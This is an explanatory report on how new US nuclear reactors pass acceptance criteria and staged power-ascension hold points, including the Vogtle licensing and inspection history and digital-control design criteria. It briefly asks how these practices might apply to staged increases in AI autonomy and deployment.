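# Nuclear plant acceptance criteria and power ascension hold points, and their use as a model for AI deployment

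## How does a new reactor get from construction to full power?

A new nuclear power reactor in the United States takes months to reach full output, through a fixed sequence of tests. The owner first shows that the finished plant meets written acceptance criteria, then loads the fuel, starts a chain reaction at almost no power, and raises the power in steps. At certain stages, called hold points, the owner may not raise the power further until named people have reviewed and approved the test results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors, makes the rules, and sends inspectors. The owner's staff and the plant's suppliers run the tests.

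### Fission, rods and water

A power reactor boils water using heat from fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, releasing heat and two or three new neutrons, which may split further nuclei. If each fission leads on average to exactly one more, the chain reaction runs steadily and engineers call the reactor critical. This is the normal running condition at any power, from almost nothing up to the maximum.

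Control rods absorb neutrons. Operators slide them into the core, where the fuel sits, to slow the reaction, and withdraw them to let it grow. A scram is a rapid shutdown in which the rods go in within a few seconds, either because an operator ordered it or because a measurement crossed a limit and tripped the protection system. The coolant carries heat away from the fuel. In all commercial power reactors now running in the United States, it is ordinary water.

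These reactors are either boiling-water or pressurized-water reactors. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water around the fuel liquid. That water heats a second loop of water through metal tubes, and steam from the second loop drives the turbine. Operators of a boiling-water reactor can change its power by pumping water through the core faster or slower, as well as by moving control rods, so its test conditions are combinations of power and flow.

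Rated power is the highest steady heat output that the license allows, measured in megawatts thermal (MWt). About a third of the heat becomes electricity.

### From construction tests to commercial operation

GE-Hitachi's *ABWR Design Control Document Tier 2* (2010), which describes a large boiling-water reactor, divides testing into construction, preoperational and startup tests. In construction tests, workers check individual parts of the plant. They flush the pipes, fill them under pressure to find leaks, check the wiring, calibrate instruments and switch equipment on for the first time. Preoperational tests, done before any fuel is in the reactor, check whether whole systems perform as the design requires. They also run new machinery long enough for early defects to appear and give the permanent staff practice. The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (Regulatory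 Guide 1.68, 2013) puts the usual minimum at about nine months for preoperational testing and three for startup. Owners are expected to justify anything much shorter.

Startup begins with fuel loading. The reactor then reaches criticality for the first time and goes through low-power tests, during which its own heat brings the water to working temperature and pressure. In the GE-Hitachi design, this heating takes about 5 percent of rated power. Power ascension is the increase from low power to 100 percent. Commercial operation starts when testing is over and the owner puts the plant into regular service.

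Some of this testing has to wait until the reactor is producing a great deal of heat. The NRC's examples are closing the main steam isolation valves against a high flow of steam and checking how the whole plant behaves when the turbine suddenly loses its entire electrical load. The criteria that a plant must meet before fueling therefore cannot cover everything, and the owner tests the rest as the reactor's power is raised in steps. The same guide advises ordering the startup tests so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment.

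The second reactor at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, a boiling-water unit with a rated power of 3,293 MWt, went through this process in 1984. Sheranko (1985) gives the dates in *Susquehanna Steam Electric Station Unit No. 2 Startup Report*. The company received a license for low-power operation on March 23. The next day the crew began putting neutron sources into the core, noticed a piece of plastic pinched under a fuel support, took the source out, retrieved the plastic and sent a diver down to check that the vessel was clean. Fuel loading ran from March 28 to April 13, and the reactor first went critical on the evening of May 8. Over the next two weeks the crew heated it up in stages, stopping to inspect piping and measure how fast selected control rods went in.

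Then on May 28, as operators were shutting the reactor down for repairs to another system, a valve that lets steam bypass the turbine behaved erratically. Reactor power jumped, the valve stuck open, and the operators scrammed the reactor. When mechanics took the valve apart, they found a chipping hammer between its disc and its seat.

At that point the plant still had only its low-power license. It received its full-power license on June 27, first supplied electricity to the grid on July 3, and reached 100 percent power on September 28, six months to the day after fuel loading began. The unit shut down for a long outage in October, and when Sheranko wrote in January 1985, it had not yet entered commercial operation and a few startup tests remained.

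### Why power is the quantity that goes up in steps

A hammer in a steam valve is a nuisance at low power and could be much worse at full power, because much of what makes a reactor dangerous grows with its output. At higher power, the fuel produces heat faster, and the coolant has to remove it at the same rate. The reactor also accumulates more fission products, the mostly radioactive fragments left by fission, which are the main radioactive material an accident could release. The NRC notes that engineers can correct a design or construction fault more easily if they find it before the reactor has produced much power and accumulated many fission products.

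Fission products also go on giving off heat after the chain reaction has stopped. This is decay heat, and no control rod has any effect on it. Just after shutdown it comes to roughly 6 to 7 percent of the power at which the reactor was running. Suppose the Susquehanna reactor scrams after a long period at full power. Taking 6.5 percent as the middle of the range, the fuel is still producing

0.065 × 3,293 MW ≈ 214 MW.

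If the same reactor has been running at only 5 percent of rated power, its earlier output was about 165 MW, and the decay heat is

0.065 × 165 MW ≈ 11 MW.

Cooling systems have to remove that heat whatever else has gone wrong. The staff have far more time to find a way to remove it at 11 MW than at 214 MW.

How long the reactor has been running matters too. A rough formula, which goes back to work by the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner in the 1940s, is

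P(t) ≈ 0.066 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)],

where P₀ is the earlier power, T is how long the reactor ran at that power, and t is the time since shutdown, with both times in seconds. After a year at full power, the formula gives the Susquehanna reactor about 35 MW of decay heat an hour after shutdown and about 15 MW a day after. If it had run at full power for only a single day, the figure a day after shutdown would be about 3 MW. The heat in the first seconds depends almost wholly on the power level, because short-lived fission products build up quickly. The heat that lingers depends on the length of the run as well. A short test program at modest power therefore keeps both down.

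Power is also easy to measure and reduce. Neutron detectors in or around the core track it continuously, and a scram cuts fission power within seconds. If a test goes badly, operators can see the problem and shut off most of the heat. They cannot shut off the decay heat, but it is proportional to the power level they had reached.

Most of the danger to the public comes from the reactor's heat, stored radioactivity and decay heat, and raising power in steps increases these gradually. But some accidents in which a control rod suddenly leaves the core are most severe when the reactor is critical at very low power, and designers analyze those cases separately.

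### What the tests are for

It would be natural to think of startup testing as a check on workmanship, and partly it is. The NRC lists six main objectives for an initial test program, the name it gives to preoperational and startup testing together:

1. to give further assurance that the design is adequate;
2. to validate the analytical models, as far as practical;
3. to check that the assumptions behind predictions of the plant's response to disturbances and accidents are correct, or err on the safe side;
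4. to give assurance that the builders followed the design;
5. to make the operating and technical staff familiar with the plant;
6. to try out the operating and emergency procedures.

The second and third are about calculations. They are on the list because a reactor's worst accidents are too dangerous to stage as tests. An owner can't, for example, break a main coolant pipe at full power to check that the emergency cooling works. The case for the plant's safety in such an accident rests on computer models, and the startup tests compare those models with the real plant under milder conditions. Even when every pump and valve works, a test can reveal a problem if the plant responds differently from the prediction.

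### One license or two

The order of the tests is much the same whatever license a plant has, but the NRC makes its decisions at different times depending on the license. The older route, Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has two steps, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. A company first applies for a construction permit, with design information, data on the site and an analysis of hypothetical accidents. The law requires a public hearing before the NRC grants the permit. Later the company applies for an operating license, with a report on the final design, and people whose interests the license might affect can ask for another hearing.

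The two-step licensing process let the NRC and outside parties reopen the debate over a plant after the company had spent most of the money. Utility executives named this as one of the financial risks of building a new plant when the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, asked them about it for its 1989 report *Reviving the Nuclear Option*. State and local bodies had recently delayed the start-up of two completed plants, Shoreham in New York and Seabrook in New Hampshire, where even licenses for low-power testing were disputed.

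The NRC also wanted companies to build standard designs, which it expected to be safer. In an early legislative proposal, it asked Congress for a combined construction permit and operating license, which it said would help it review essentially complete designs before construction. The agency later concluded that it could do much of this under its existing powers, as it explained in the Federal Register when it issued Part 52 in April 1989. Some commenters on the draft accused the NRC of promoting the industry and shutting out local governments and citizens. Others said the licensing process was the reason companies had stopped ordering reactors.

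A combined license under Part 52 allows a company to build a plant and, if it meets certain conditions, to run it. The main condition is a set of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC), written into the license before construction. At the end of construction, the NRC checks whether the plant meets the criteria. Opponents can obtain a hearing then only by showing that the plant has not met them or will not, so they cannot reopen questions that the NRC settled earlier.

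Opponents challenged this narrowing in court, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rules in July 1992, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Nuclear Info. Resource Serv. v. NRC* (1992). Three months later Congress, whose auditors had reported the utilities' complaint, wrote the arrangement into the Atomic Energy Act. That provision of the U.S. Code requires the NRC to find that the plant meets the prescribed criteria before it operates.

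Part 52 thus moves the debate over a plant's design to before construction, when changes cost little. It also requires someone to write down, years ahead, what a satisfactory plant will look like. Few companies have tried it. According to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, 98 percent of the plants operating in the United States were licensed under Part 50; the exceptions are Units 3 and 4 at Vogtle, in Georgia.

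The rules are also changing. In March 2026 the NRC published a third, optional route, Part 53, which it says any type of reactor can use. In July it proposed what it called its most comprehensive update of reactor licensing in decades (NRC, 2026). As of September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed February 2027 as the expected date of the final version. For very small reactors that companies hope to license in large numbers, the agency decided against a combined-license approach in its proposed rule because of the ITAAC requirements (Federal Register, 2026).

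Developers of AI systems also must decide how fast to increase a system's freedom to act unsupervised or the scale of its deployment. Which parts of nuclear practice, from the written criteria to the hold points and the later control of changes, could govern those increases, and which work only because of features specific to reactors?

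## What must be shown before fuel is loaded?

A combined license lists every check that a new plant must pass before it first loads fuel. Section 185b of the Atomic Energy Act, part of the arrangement that Congress wrote into law in 1992, requires the NRC to include these inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) in the license. The NRC must also ensure during construction that the license holder (the licensee) performs the inspections, tests and analyses, and must find at the end that the plant meets the criteria. The agency restated these duties in *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022), the notice that cleared a new reactor in Georgia for operation.

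By law, the criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the licensee has built the plant, and will run it, in conformity with the license, the Act and the NRC's rules. "Sufficient" means that meeting every criterion is enough at this stage, and "necessary" excludes requirements that add nothing. Reasonable assurance is a lower standard than proof, so the criteria need not establish that the plant is flawless. Because they test conformity with the license, a plant that faithfully follows a mistaken design could pass.

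### What an entry looks like

ITAAC tables have three columns. The first gives a design commitment, meaning what the finished plant will have or do. The second gives the inspection, test or analysis that will check it. The third gives the acceptance criterion, the result that counts as success.

GE-Hitachi's ABWR, for example, has a standby liquid control system as a backup to its control rods. If the rods fail to shut the reactor down, the system pumps in a solution of boron, a strong neutron absorber. The commitment for such a system might be that its pumps can inject the solution fast enough against reactor pressure. The matching test would run the installed pumps against that pressure, and the criterion would be a minimum flow. Engineers can run this test with plain water and no fuel, so they can finish it before the reactor first goes critical.

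At Vogtle Units 3 and 4, which are Westinghouse AP1000 pressurized-water reactors, one entry required the builders to pressurize a set of water tanks with nitrogen for a flow test. Another set a minimum density of 100 pounds per cubic foot for the dried coating in the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Entry 801 requires physical separation between the plant's independent sets of safety-related electrical cable, and between those sets and its ordinary cable.

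According to the NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)*, most ITAAC come from the design certification, which is the NRC's approval of a standard reactor design, and the rest are specific to the site. Some ITAAC, called design acceptance criteria, check design work that was unfinished when the NRC approved the design.

Each entry is a legal requirement that the licensee must satisfy as written. A licensee that fails to meet one may fix the plant and try again. Otherwise, it must ask the NRC to amend the license and, if the entry came from a certified design, also to grant an exemption from the certification.

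### How the licensee closes an item

eCFR's *Inspection during construction; ITAAC schedules and notifications; NRC notices* sets out the procedure. The licensee may keep building at its own risk before the NRC has accepted that any of the criteria are met. The licensee gives the NRC a schedule for the checks and updates it every six months, then every 30 days in the last year before it plans to load fuel.

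When the licensee finishes an item, it sends the NRC a closure notice with enough information to show that it did the work and that the plant meets the criterion. The NRC introduced this requirement in 2007 and made clear that the licensee had the burden of proof and that a statement of success alone was not enough.

A pump may pass its test years before fueling, and in the meantime a worker can damage it or an engineer can discover a mistake in the test calculations. In 2012, the NRC filled this gap. *Requirements for Maintenance of Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria* requires a licensee to report anything it learns that materially changes the basis for an earlier finding that a criterion was met, and to show that the plant still meets that criterion.

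As fueling approaches, the process runs to a calendar:

| Days before planned fuel loading | Step |
|---|---|
| 270 | Latest day for the licensee to tell the NRC when it plans to load fuel |
| 225 | Latest day for the licensee to explain how it will complete every item still open |
| 210 | The NRC aims to publish a notice of intended operation, and the public has 60 days to request a hearing |
| 150 | Hearing requests close, if the notice came out on day 210 |

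The 225-day notice exists largely for the public's benefit. Many tests are still to come at that point, so an opponent has to be able to argue that the plant *will not* meet a criterion, which requires knowing what the licensee plans to do. The licensee must therefore describe the specific procedures and analytical methods it will use for each open item.

Even so, the right to a hearing is narrow. The person asking must have standing, meaning an interest that the plant's operation could affect. They must also make an initial showing both that a criterion was missed and that the failure would have specific operational consequences that undermine reasonable assurance of adequate protection of the public. This is hard for an outsider who has to work from the licensee's own notices. If the NRC grants a hearing, the commissioners can still let the plant operate in the meantime if they find that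 the public will be adequately protected during that period.

Once every item is closed, the licensee sends an "all ITAAC complete" notice. If the NRC's staff agree, the agency makes the 103(g) finding and the licensee may load fuel. The ITAAC then stop being regulatory requirements, except for any that are the subject of a hearing. Other parts of the license govern the startup tests that follow.

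### What the NRC checks for itself

NRC staff review every closure notice but inspect only a sample of the work behind them. For the AP1000, they chose the sample in advance. They ranked the ITAAC by the expected safety benefit of inspecting them, grouped them into families by type of work and area of construction, and required an inspection of at least one item in each family.

During construction, NRC staff publish notices in the Federal Register of the inspections, tests and analyses that the licensee has successfully completed. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted the notices to also state that the plant met the matching criteria. The NRC rejected this in 2007 and again in 2012. So the staff sign off on the work item by item, but the agency makes its finding on the criteria only once, for the whole plant, when construction is complete.

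### Vogtle Units 3 and 4

The NRC licensed both Vogtle units on February 10, 2012. Southern Nuclear, the operator, reported on July 29, 2022 that all 398 ITAAC for Unit 3 were complete, and the NRC made its first 103(g) finding on August 3. For Unit 4, the company reported completion on July 20, 2023, and the NRC made its finding on July 28 (*Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 4*, 2023). The NRC based both findings mainly on its review of Southern Nuclear's notices and on its own inspections of the work.

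The agency thus took five days for one unit and eight for the other, after more than a decade of checking. Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024), in *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, the NRC's review of its own oversight at Vogtle, credit extensive preparation. The staff feared a surge of closure notices at the end of construction, so they rehearsed the process with the licensee, held weekly public meetings and reviewed the licensee's plans for open items early. This evidence suggests that Part 52 achieved one of its purposes, which was to keep finished plants from standing idle while regulators deliberated.

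The review also gives the planned and actual inspection hours. It reports the actual hours as percentages of the estimates, which come to roughly the following:

| Type of work | Estimate per unit | Unit 3, actual | Unit 4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inspection of ITAAC work | 15,000 | 19,350 | 10,200 |
| Direct inspection of programs, such as security | 10,000 | 12,200 | 7,000 |
| Response to problems and allegations | 5,000 | under 750 | under 600 |
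| Technical support | 5,000 | 2,250 | 1,400 |

Direct inspection of the two units took about 48,750 hours in total, close to the NRC's estimate of 50,000, but Unit 3 took far more of that time than Unit 4. Both figures are for a first attempt at the process. The only other site to start the same process was V.C. Summer in South Carolina, where the owner stopped building two AP1000s in July 2017, long before any finding.

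Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC ensured adequate protection of the public, caused no unnecessary delay and used its resources broadly as planned. The agency is judging its own performance here, and the review's detailed cases are more informative than its overall conclusion.

### The cables at Unit 3

A reactor has several independent divisions of safety-related cable, so that a fire or electrical fault in one leaves the others working. This protection depends on the builders keeping the divisions apart from one another and from ordinary cables, which they often failed to do at Unit 3. Southern Nuclear began finding these separation errors in November 2020, when its staff walked through the plant to check. NRC inspectors found others inside electrical cabinets in April 2021, and the agency opened a special inspection that June.

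The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finalized two findings in November 2021 and explained them in a letter to the company, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2021). One was that Southern Nuclear had failed to identify and correct problems promptly. Safety-related and ordinary cables were not properly separated in about 600 places across 22 systems, and there were faults in the structural and earthquake protection of the trays and conduits that carry the cables. Quality-control staff had missed such faults in at least 26 completed work packages. In other cases, they had spotted a fault and sent it back to be fixed, but had not entered it in the company's problem-tracking system because they regarded the work as still in progress. As a result, the trend went unnoticed for a long time.

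The other finding was that the builders had not followed the drawings for 16 cabinets of the switchgear that trips the reactor and its coolant pumps.

The NRC rates the safety significance of construction findings by color, from green (very low) through white (low to moderate) and yellow to red. Its standard method gave a yellow rating for the cabinets, but that rating was based on the assumption that the affected systems had failed completely. They still worked, and the danger was that a fault in an ordinary cable could spread to them. Southern Nuclear submitted a risk calculation that gave a green rating. The NRC's staff saw merit in the company's method but doubted its data on how often cables fail, and questioned whether it had properly allowed for one cause disabling several cables at once. They rated both findings white.

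Southern Nuclear also argued that its first survey had found faulty separation in only 7 percent of the installed population. The NRC replied that this figure covered only the separation faults known by the end of April 2021 and no structural faults.

The two violations were of the NRC's quality assurance rules, which apply throughout construction, not of the ITAAC. But a closure notice depends heavily on the licensee's own records, and some of those records were wrong at Unit 3. Anyone who relied on those 26 packages to close an item would have had paperwork showing that faulty work was sound. The ITAAC process is only as reliable as the quality control it depends on, and at Vogtle people discovered the problem only by going back to look at the cables.

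According to the trade publication Utility Dive, the NRC said it would not authorize fuel loading until the company finished the repairs and met the standards in its license. The agency planned to inspect the plant room by room for effects on the ITAAC, and to conduct a separate follow-up inspection of whether the company had understood and corrected the causes. In another case, NRC inspectors recorded a finding directly against ITAAC 801, and the licensee reworked the cables to restore the required separation. The 103(g) finding of August 2022 covered every criterion in Unit 3's license, including those on cable separation.

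### Criteria that were too tight or too vague

Some of the trouble with the ITAAC at Vogtle had little to do with safety. When the builders were ready for one flow test, the plant's nitrogen system wasn't finished. Compressed air was technically acceptable, but the ITAAC entry specified nitrogen, so the licensee had to apply for a license amendment and an exemption before it could use air.

The coating criterion caused a similar problem. The NRC found one batch with a density of 99.88 pounds per cubic foot, about a tenth of a percent below the minimum of 100. The licensee had to analyze the batch and submit a report justifying its use, which the agency then had to review. Another criterion was meant to ensure that pipes and vessels would hold pressure, but its drafters cited a whole section of an engineering code. The code also forbids weld spatter, so even harmless spatter became an obstacle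 to closing the item. The NRC eventually created a category of minor findings for such cases.

Other entries were too vague. Several called for tests at "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow, but no document gave values for these. The licensee and the NRC disagreed about what the term meant, including for a test of the valves that release pressure from the reactor in an emergency. Opening and closing these valves under full operating conditions would have discharged the contents of the pressurizer, the vessel that controls the reactor's pressure, into the containment. Another entry covered barriers against unauthorized access. The licensee thought it only had to inspect their arrangement, but the NRC had meant it to check that they worked as well, and the licensee eventually tested them.

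Nist and Lopez-Santiago recommend clearer terms, fewer unnecessary details and more flexible limits. These aims conflict to some extent, because the coating entry needed a less rigid number while the entries on pre-operational conditions had no numbers and needed them. Adding a tolerance to the 100-pound limit would not permanently solve the problem either, since a later batch could fall just outside the tolerance. The more promising advice is for the licensee and the NRC to discuss in detail, well before the test, how each item will be closed, because some disagreements at Vogtle emerged only when inspectors arrived.

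To reduce the number of notices, the licensee got permission to merge some ITAAC into larger ones. It then couldn't close the merged ITAAC until near the end of construction, even where it had finished parts of the work years before.

The NRC's inspectors struggled to work through their preselected sample because they had to be there at the right time to inspect a particular weld or valve, and the construction schedule kept changing. They ended up "chasing" the items on their list, as Nist and Lopez-Santiago put it, and missed other work they could have watched. The rule of one item per family also required them to inspect some low-risk items. The staff dropped that rule during the project, and the review recommends that inspectors on future projects choose a representative sample as the work proceeds, which it argues would give equal assurance. That seems plausible, although a list fixed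 in advance has the advantage that nobody can quietly drop the inconvenient items.

Southern Nuclear asked that ITAAC not duplicate requirements already in the regulations. The NRC rejected this change. It said the law requires ITAAC to give assurance that the plant complies with the regulations, so an existing regulation on a subject is no reason to leave out the check.

### What cannot be checked without fuel

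One entry in Vogtle's acceptance criteria was impossible to satisfy. It required an as-built inspection of the protective sheaths on the cables for the thermocouples, which measure temperature in the core. Workers can't install the thermocouples until the fuel is in, but the licensee can't load fuel until the NRC has found that the plant meets every criterion. Southern Nuclear asked the NRC in October 2021 to remove the words "as-built" from the entry, and the NRC agreed.

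That was a drafting error, but it reflects a limit on every ITAAC, which is that no criterion can depend on a chain reaction or the heat it produces. An ITAAC can require an analysis that predicts, for example, how the core's power will respond when a control rod moves, but only the startup tests can check the prediction.

Some of the licensee's routine programs raise the same difficulty. The NRC's inspection procedures called for samples showing how well the maintenance and periodic equipment inspection programs worked in practice. Such evidence exists only once a plant is running, so the construction inspectors couldn't finish their inspection program on time. Nist and Lopez-Santiago suggest leaving that part to the inspectors who oversee operating plants.

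### What the 2026 rules would change

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The new rules cannot abolish ITAAC for combined licenses, because the Atomic Energy Act requires them and only Congress can remove that requirement. The NRC can change how licensees amend ITAAC and how many plants need them.

The July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, addresses the first of these. A licensee that wanted to change an ITAAC from a certified design would still need a license amendment, but not an exemption as well. In the nitrogen case, Southern Nuclear would have made one application instead of two. The NRC's reason is that the second review added no assurance of safety at Vogtle. For existing certified designs, the proposal would also specify that ITAAC include only the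 method and the acceptance criterion, not the design commitment in the first column. For future designs, it would limit the most tightly controlled part of the certification to ITAAC and general descriptions of what systems do. The aim is to keep out the kind of detail that made Vogtle's builders return to the NRC over minor matters.

Another part of the same proposal would let companies offer alternatives to "acceptance criteria", a term that could easily cause confusion. Here it means limits in the regulations themselves, many of them fixed numbers for temperature, pressure or radiation dose, as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters in July that he expected the commissioners to take up a final version of the proposal around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

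*Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), which the NRC proposed in May, would do without ITAAC for very small reactors. The NRC explains that ITAAC were designed with light-water reactors in mind, and that a hearing on their closure could lengthen licensing. A company with a final design could instead apply for a construction permit and an operating license together, and face a single safety review and at most one hearing. The NRC hopes to issue operating licenses in 6 to 12 months this way. The executive order set a deadline of November 23, 2026 for the final rule.

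Two other changes are already final. In April 2026, the NRC (2026) gave itself more flexibility in conducting mandatory hearings, which it must hold in certain licensing cases even if no one requests them. In October, the NRC issued a rule on designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorized as demonstration reactors. A company applying for a commercial license can now cite that authorization as evidence that the design performs its safety functions. The company must identify which NRC requirements the authorization satisfies and account for any changes since then in the design, the hazards, the site or the assumptions behind the safety case.

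The October rule covers applications under Parts 50, 52 and 53 and concerns the evidence for a design. A successful demonstration reactor can't show that the builders of a later plant kept its cables apart, so a company that uses this route to a combined license will still have to close ITAAC before it loads fuel.

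## How can a design be approved before its digital controls are finished?

ITAAC check a plant against a design that the NRC has already approved. In 1991, however, the first designs submitted under Part 52 turned out to be incomplete. GE's ABWR and Combustion Engineering's System 80+, a pressurized-water reactor, both lacked details that NRC reviewers normally expected before deciding whether a design was safe. The most troublesome gap was in digital instrumentation and control, the computers that read the plant's sensors, decide when to scram the reactor, and start the emergency pumps.

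Part 52 requires an application to contain enough information for the NRC to reach a final conclusion on all safety questions before it certifies a design. Early in 1991 the commissioners also told their staff that a design should be complete, except for details that depended on the site, the purchased equipment or the finished construction. In *Use of Design Acceptance Criteria During 10 CFR Part 52 Design Certification*, James Taylor (1992), the NRC's most senior staff official, proposed certifying criteria for the unfinished parts and having the licensee show later that the finished design met them.

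### Why the vendors left parts out

Four areas were unfinished: the piping, the radiation shielding and ventilation, the control room, and the digital controls. The vendors gave two reasons.

One reason was that control-room and computer technology was changing so fast that it would be unwise to fix the details many years before anyone built a plant. Nobody knew in 1992 when the next order would come. Harold Lewis, a physicist who advised the NRC, told the commissioners that he had visited the half-built Diablo Canyon plant in California in 1974 with people who knew the control rooms of particle accelerators. They were appalled by the plant's control room, and the plant did not enter service until the mid-1980s.

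The other reason was that some calculations need data about equipment that nobody has bought yet. To finish the stress analysis of a pipe, an engineer has to know how much load the valve or pump at its end can bear, which varies between manufacturers. Shielding calculations also depend on which components will hold radioactive fluid and how much they might leak.

### Approving a process

Taylor defined design acceptance criteria as the limits, parameters, procedures and attributes that the NRC relies on in a few technical areas when it decides that a design is safe. Each criterion becomes an ITAAC and has to be objective, so that someone can measure, test or analyze it by a method approved in advance. The criteria also have to be tight enough that any later design that satisfied them would leave the NRC's safety conclusion unchanged.

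For piping, the criteria mostly specify a calculation method. The NRC reviews sample analyses and approves the method, and the licensee later applies it to the real pipes and valves. No single calculation can show that a control room or a computer program is sound, so in those areas the NRC approved a development process.

The staff divided their review of the digital controls into two parts. Before certification, they would examine block diagrams for problems such as whether one failure could disable a safety function and whether the signals in separate channels were isolated from each other. The second part covered how the licensee would turn these functions into working software. An early ITAAC would check the licensee's software development procedures, and later ones would check key steps during development.

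Software engineers commonly divide such work into phases, each of which leaves documents or test results behind. For a function that trips the reactor when the pressure is too high, the checks might look like this:

| Phase | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Planning | The developers have written plans for testing, for controlling changes and for independent review |
| Requirements | The specification gives the trip pressure, the response time and what the software does if a sensor fails |
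| Design | Each requirement corresponds to an identified part of the program |
| Coding | Reviewers have compared the code with the design and tested each part |
| Integration | The parts work together on the actual hardware |
| Validation | People independent of the developers have tested the whole system against the original requirements |

The finished ABWR criteria had 20 entries of this kind, according to the *Final Report on the Use of the Design Acceptance Criteria Process* (1994) by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of experts that reviews reactor safety for the NRC independently of its staff. Six entries were for human factors, six for radiation protection, five for digital controls and three for piping. GE kept a similar division for its next design, the ESBWR. GE Nuclear Energy's *ESBWR Design Control Document Tier 2 Chapter 14 Initial Test Program* (2005)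 treats software development as a separate topic, alongside piping, human factors and radiation protection.

### What would satisfy a criterion

Under the first criterion in Taylor's plan for the control room, the licensee would have to set up a design review team whose composition and qualifications met stated requirements. An inspector could verify this from a staff list and résumés. Other criteria would cover the team's procedures for analyzing operators' tasks and building prototypes, and later ones would cover tests with real operators.

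The ACRS's *Closure of Design Acceptance Criteria for New Reactors* (2010) describes a less reassuring criterion for digital controls. It called for a failure modes and effects analysis of the protection system, in which engineers work out how each part could fail and what would happen next. To pass, the licensee needed only a report concluding that the analysis had been completed successfully. There were no criteria for judging the analysis itself, so a poor analysis with a favorable conclusion would have met the requirement as written.

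The committee called this criterion inadequate. A meaningful check would need someone who knew the technique well enough to tell whether the engineers had missed a failure. The NRC had introduced these criteria on the understanding that they would be objective, but the only objective part of this one was whether the report existed.

### The dispute over promises

The ACRS supported the idea in February 1992, provided that the NRC used such criteria only where there was a good reason for the missing detail and where it could write practical, technically unambiguous criteria. ACRS members disagreed about how far to go, and they debated this in front of the commissioners on March 5, as recorded in the NRC's *Periodic Meeting with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (1992).

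Lewis, the most enthusiastic, said that NRC reviewers only ever looked at a small fraction of a design and that there was "a kind of pretense" of a complete review. He preferred to set functional requirements and hold people to them. He compared this to a city's building code. The city does not examine every detail of a house before construction, but owners who break the code may have to tear the house down.

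Charles Wylie, who had spent 35 years designing power plants, couldn't see how criteria could replace drawings. To judge the effects of a fire, a flood or a broken pipe, a reviewer has to know where the equipment is and which rooms the cables and ducts pass through. Carlyle Michelson thought a vendor could complete perhaps 95 percent of the design without data on purchased equipment. He pointed out that much the same written requirements had existed for 20 years, and the industry had still "done some lousy jobs."

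NRC chairman Ivan Selin, who broadly supported the arrangement, described it as accepting a promise. Any assessment of an unbuilt plant, he said, amounts to a judgment that it can be safe "if certain promises are kept," and the NRC has to decide which promises are worth the risk.

James Carroll's position seems the most useful for separating the four areas. He was fairly relaxed about floods, fires and pressure in closed rooms, because vendors had analyzed them many times and the staff knew how to write good criteria for them. He was less sure that anyone was "smart enough" to write meaningful criteria for control rooms or digital protection systems. The committee's two conditions therefore conflict for new technology, which gives a vendor the best reason to postpone the details but leaves the NRC with the least experience of what to ask for. For piping, good criteria were available, but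 much of the excuse for needing them was weak.

The commissioners also worried about standardization, one of the main purposes of Part 52. If each buyer finished the controls in its own way, plants with the same certificate could end up quite different. Selin expected cost to prevent this. A second buyer who preferred Motorola chips to the first buyer's Intel chips would have to repeat an expensive demonstration, so he thought most buyers would copy the first plant. Chester Siess of the ACRS replied that there might then be four plants with the same weakness.

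### Why software was the hard case

Selin, who knew more about software than about pipes, doubted that a complete design would have helped the reviewers much. He said nobody can "see all the traps" by reading flow charts and source code, so the developers have to build the software and test it.

But testing has limits too. A program that reads 64 on/off signals has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations of inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take about 585 million years. Real control software also reads continuous measurements and remembers earlier values, so the order of events can matter. An engineer who has measured a pump's flow at two pressures can usually make a good estimate for the pressures in between, but a program can give the right answer at every value tested and the wrong one at a value between them. If neither reading nor testing a program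 is enough, it makes sense to control how the developers work, and this is the best argument for approving a process.

Software also weakens the reactor's usual protection against faults, which is redundancy. Imagine a protection system with four channels, any two of which can trip the reactor. The trip fails only if at least three channels fail. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing the trip is about

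4 × (0.001)³ = 4 × 10⁻⁹.

Now suppose that 1 percent of those channel failures come from a cause that disables all four at once. That adds

0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵,

which is 2,500 times larger. This is a common-cause failure. Four pumps can share a cause too, such as a bad batch of oil, but they tend to wear out at different times. Four channels running the same program contain exactly the same mistakes, and if they receive the same inputs, they will probably make the same mistake at the same moment. More copies of the program would not help.

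The NRC required both a careful development process and a backup that is independent of the main system and different from it. With the backup, the NRC does not have to assume that the approved process will produce faultless software. In 1992 the staff proposed a separate set of safety-grade displays and controls in the main control room. The ACRS thought the requirement essential but was open to other ways of meeting it, according to an NRC record of its advice. GE's certified material for the ABWR included diverse backup features for a worst-case failure of this kind. The policy was still changing in 2022, when the ACRS considered a staff paper on expanding it, according to an NRC list of the committee's correspondence.

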